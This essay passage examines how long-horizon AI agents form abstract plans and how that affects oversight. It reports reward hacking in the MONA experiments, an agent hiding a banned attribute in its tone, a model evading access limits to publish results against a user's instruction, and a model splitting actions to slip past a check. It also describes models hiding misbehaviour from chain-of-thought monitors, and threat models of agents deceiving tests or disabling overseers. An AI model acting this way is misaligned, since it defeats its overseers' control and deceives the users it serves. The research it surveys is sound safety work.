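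Mathematics may soon supply clearer evidence. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. NDTV likewise mentions that a researcher at Anthropic had used Claude to solve one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A long proof usually depends on lemmas, smaller results that are proved once and then used as single steps. If Claude devised new lemmas that made the proof possible, it would have invented useful levels for a problem people had worked on for more than a century. Whether it did depends on how the researcher and the model divided the work.

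According to Zvi, Anthropic also used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The shortening is interesting because one way to shorten a proof is to find a general step that replaces many specific ones.

### Projects of a month or a year

The simplest forecast for longer projects extends the existing trend. If a model's 50% time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic (June 2026) gave in *When AI builds itself*, it would reach a working month of 160 hours around the middle of 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. Anthropic wrote that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take people weeks, if the trend holds. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

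Croxton (November 2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. Zvi, in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. By contrast, the median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey (June 2026), put AGI at 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century.

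A trend line doesn't take account of where the levels come from. It assumes that whatever carried models from minutes to hours will also carry them to years. The three explanations imply different things about when that would fail:

| If this is right | Month-long projects | Year-long projects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines must learn to invent levels | Agents succeed where people or existing material divide up the work, and stall elsewhere | More computing power brings little progress on unfamiliar projects | After ordinary training, an agent completes an unfamiliar project with a division of the work that neither its designers nor its data contained |
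| Training can replace explicit levels | Success rises steadily as agents train on longer tasks | Agents succeed if designers can provide enough practice and intermediate rewards | Success levels off despite much more practice, until designers add a hierarchy |
| Language already holds the levels | Agents succeed first in fields with good written methods | Agents can run familiar kinds of project but not ones that need new methods | Agents do equally well without relevant text, or fail at familiar projects although they can do every part |

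More than one of these views can be partly right. Models may learn enough levels of abstraction from text to do most existing jobs, yet still be unable to invent new levels. This best fits the evidence so far from software and research, though the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the reported proof suggest that models may not lack that ability for long. If this view is right, AI's early effects on the economy would be large, because most work is familiar, but progress in new fields would still depend on people.

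Long projects are hard to train on because each attempt takes so long. OpenAI Five could learn from the equivalent of 147 complete games in one update, but an agent that works on month-long projects in real time finishes only 12 in a year. Developers can get more attempts by running many copies at once, and agents often work faster than people. Developers can also reward intermediate results, as OpenAI's designers did in Dota 2. But then people have to know which intermediate results are worth having, and in an unfamiliar project, the agent is supposed to find out much of that itself.

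To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same agent two month-long projects of similar difficulty, one in a field with established methods and one in an artificial field with its own rules and no literature. In half of the runs, people would also divide the project into parts for the agent. If the agent did badly only in the artificial field, and did well there when people divided the project, it would be able to carry out the work but not find the levels itself. If the division made no difference in either field, the agent would have either found suitable levels itself or managed without them.

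## What human-written and machine-made levels mean for oversight

A month-long project contains too many small actions for a person to check one by one, so a supervisor has to read a plan of perhaps a dozen large steps and judge whether each one went well. The supervisor can know what the steps mean if people wrote them, but has to work out what machine-made steps are before judging them.

### What a supervisor gets from a written hierarchy

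In Russell's resource-gathering game, every peasant follows steps that people wrote, such as "get wood" and "drop the wood off". The program learned the movements in between, but anyone who looks up a peasant's position in the program can tell what it is supposed to be doing. The end of each step is also a natural place to stop and check the result, such as whether the wood has arrived.

The hierarchy also limits what the system can choose. In Dietterich's taxi problem, the Navigate subtask contains only the four moves, so the taxi can't drop off its passenger halfway, even if the program has learned that doing so is valuable. A supervisor may accept such limits even if they exclude the best route, because they also exclude dangerous ones.

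### Approving a step approves every way of doing it

A supervisor who knows what a step is for may still not know how the system will carry it out. If a plan has six abstract actions with ten refinements each, approving the plan means approving a million detailed versions of it. If one refinement of each action is unacceptable, 468,559 of those versions (10^6 − 9^6) contain at least one unacceptable refinement. The system chooses the version that does best by its own measure, rather than one at random, and that version may be one of the unacceptable ones.

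A planner needs only one refinement that works, but a supervisor needs all of them to be acceptable. In terms of the reachable sets of Marthi and colleagues, with B as the set of unacceptable outcomes, the supervisor's condition is

REACH(s, h) ∩ B = ∅

An upper description covers every reachable state, so it could establish this in advance. But it describes only the facts people thought to include, and only as they stand at the end of the step. A description of "go to San Francisco airport" might record where the traveller and his car end up, but not that he jumped the ticket barrier on the way.

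An approved step can go wrong even when the agent follows the plan. Suppose a supervisor wants a function that counts the vowels a, e, i, o and u in a word, and approves a plan to write ten tests and then write code that passes them. The agent tests only words that contain none of these vowels, such as "sky", "myth" and "rhythm", so the correct answer is always 0. It then writes a function that returns 0 for every word. Every test is correct and the code passes all ten, but the function also returns 0 for "banana", which has three vowels.

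The supervisor could ask for ten tests with different answers. The agent could then write code that lists those ten answers and fails on any other word. Each extra instruction rules out some refinements, but a supervisor who tried to rule out all the bad ones would end up dictating the code.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a two-step task of this kind. They call an undesired strategy multi-step reward hacking if it earns a high reward only through a combination of steps. In the vowel example, the easy tests let the worthless code pass. Their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the incentive to set up a later step in this way, even if the supervisor never notices the setup.

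Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_t that leads to the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

r(s_t, a_t) + γ × r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² × r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the supervisor's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the vowel example, ordinary training passes the reward for the code back to the tests that made it easy. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on how the supervisor judges them as tests. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose usefulness the supervisor can foresee.

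The team compared the two methods in three experiments, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then earned a reward for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
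- **Deciding on loans.** The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the new text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA it achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
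- **Pushing blocks.** In a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents that optimised over many steps blocked the camera with one block so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Suppose that in the third experiment the intended solution takes 10 steps and the other takes 30. The intended solution then earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the other earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so an agent that adds up the rewards of the whole episode will prefer the other.

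These are simple tasks, built to make the problem appear. In the first, the researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they think this affected what it explored. In the loan task, the supervisor's feedback mattered less than one might expect: the results hardly changed when the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The loan experiment is therefore better evidence for separating the two steps than for the value of the supervisor's approval.

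Another loan experiment shows why the approval has to be a forecast. The team let a frozen model make the loan decision after each summary and used the result as the approval. The summarizing model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen one, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead.

### When the agent knows a better plan

MONA reduces performance when the agent could find a good plan that the supervisor doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but later turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor would have predicted a poor result from the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

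Suppose the supervisor forecasts a value of 6 for the first step of a familiar plan and 2 for the first step of an unfamiliar plan that would actually bring 10. Under MONA, the agent learns the familiar plan and loses 4 points. Under ordinary training, the agent could discover the unfamiliar plan by trying it, but it could do so even if the 10 points came from a blocked camera. The supervisor can't tell in advance whether the unfamiliar plan is better or exploits the camera, so MONA gives up the plan in either case.

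The agent can still become better than its supervisor, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. The supervisor can also get help with the forecast, for example from a research team or a prediction market. Even so, this oversight could be especially limiting for a system that invents its own abstract actions, since their main appeal is that nobody had thought of them before.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that lists the ten expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately. The level of abstraction then depends on the supervisor's judgment rather than the agent's ability. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct in other ways.

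### The proposal not to build long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, propose a stricter limit. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Michael Cohen, the first author, discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition depends on what the algorithm is designed to do, so it can include flat learners as well as hierarchical ones.

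Cohen argues that very advanced reinforcement learners are dangerous because they will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and being certain of maximum reward requires removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who can switch the system off or withhold its reward. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to other long-term planners, which also have a reason to deceive people who might stand in the way of their goals.

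Developers would normally test for such behaviour before release, but the proposal rests on the claim that no test for it can be both safe and useful. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, because the agent might take it. A simulated opportunity is safe, but an agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well until it is released. Cohen expects tests that deceive the agent to work for a while, perhaps for years, and then to fail without warning once an agent detects the deception.

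Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he objects that nobody knows how to make those and not the dangerous ones. The ban would so also stop some useful systems, and he doubts that researchers can draw a tight boundary in time. He would relax the ban if researchers found a way to verify that an advanced planner is safe, and he would exempt systems that purely imitate people. In 2024 he described language models as hybrids that are technically reinforcement learners but are strong mainly because they imitate human text. Training them with reinforcement learning on long tasks makes the exemption for imitators harder to apply.

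Regulators would also need to identify dangerous agents before anyone builds them. Cohen suggests estimating the computing power needed to train one, a measure he calls rough and crude. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, finds Cohen and colleagues' case compelling but objects to that measure because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation after training. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences one action longer.

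How strict this limit is depends on what counts as an action. MAKER made more than a million moves in a harmless puzzle, while a software agent can use one command to start a program that performs thousands of operations. A regulator would have to choose a level of abstraction before counting actions.

Others object to the ban itself. Cohen says that many academics dismiss the danger as speculation, although this is his own description of his critics. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes the proposed ban seriously but advises developers to be very cautious rather than to stop. Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, in tests of recent models, saw signs of deceptive behaviour more severe than it had anticipated. This counts against the claim that testing reveals nothing, at least for today's agents.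 But the agents' activity involved a real software project, which also supports the claim that realistic tests are risky.

Cohen's earlier work describes a less drastic alternative, in which an agent in a sealed room is designed to maximize only the reward it receives during one episode. The episode ends before anyone opens the door, so the agent would gain nothing by influencing the outside world. But it also couldn't interact quickly with the economy, so companies would have little reason to choose this design.

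### When every action passes the check

Developers have meanwhile trained agents to work for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff used a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also behaved in ways the company's earlier tests had missed.

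In one case, a user told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results publicly. Reporting the results was an approved step, but the model carried it out in a way the user had ruled out. Earlier models had given up when they reached the access restrictions.

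In another case, an automated check blocked the model from doing something it was not supposed to do. The model then rearranged the work so that no single action triggered the check. OpenAI concluded that checking whether each action is allowed was no longer enough, and that a monitor also has to assess what the sequence of actions is meant to achieve.

A monitor that sees only the smaller actions has to infer the abstract action they make up, which is the reverse of a planner's job. With a written hierarchy, it could look up the current step. Without one, it has to detect harmful combinations from the actions themselves, which may be far apart. A sequence of 1,000 actions contains 499,500 pairs, and some combinations involve more than two actions.

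OpenAI suspended use of the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the work. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no detection rates, and the replayed model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

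### Reading what the model writes

In the second case, the model had openly written in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) that it was trying to get around the check. If a model makes its own plan, its chain of thought may name the steps in ordinary words, which gives the supervisor something close to a written hierarchy.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to monitor a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave because today's models reason in natural language. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so on sufficiently difficult tasks it has to write down intermediate results and read them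 back.

The opportunity is fragile because the text may not stay readable or complete. Changing the training rewards could alter what models write. If developers penalise certain statements, for instance, a model may stop making them without changing what it does, much as the loan model hid nationality in its tone. A new architecture could also let models do more of their reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking the text's legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

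OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to mention its misbehaviour there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests of that kind, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But a less readable chain of thought makes this comparison harder to interpret, because fewer flags could reflect better behaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. OpenAI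 concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information through the same group of layers several times without writing text in between (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). Studies have found that this can match the performance of standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy it. Several experts told Kahn they worried more about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself.

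Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He still expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons unrelated to architecture. The published comparison can't show how much the design contributed, because Astra and Sol differ in other ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, called for an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

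### Looking for subgoals inside the network

Some machine-made levels never appear as text. HWM's upper planner and Google's metacontroller, for example, represent abstract actions only as short lists of numbers. People supervising such a system would have to read its subgoals from its internal activity.

The probe in the Google experiments could often identify an expert's subgoal, but the researchers trained it with labels for subgoals they had designed. If a machine invents a subgoal, nobody has a label for it. People could activate the subgoal's code in many situations and describe what the system does, but they would learn only about the situations they tried. A subgoal that means "go to the red cell" in every test might mean something else in a larger maze.

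A supervisor might not need to identify every subgoal. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), by Seán Boddy and Josh Joseph, proposes measuring a system's agency from its internal representations and limiting it directly. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both work, lists possible uses, including mandatory tests for high-risk applications, limits that depend on the risk, and insurance premiums based on measured agency. However, a system with little agency may also be worse at the long projects people want it to do.

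Probes would also have to be very accurate to be useful over long periods. Suppose that one action in 10,000 serves an unwanted subgoal, and that a probe detects 95% of those actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over a million actions, it would flag 95 that serve the subgoal and 9,999 that don't, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If the probe checked larger steps instead of single actions, people would have fewer alarms to investigate, but they would again need to know where one step ends and the next begins.
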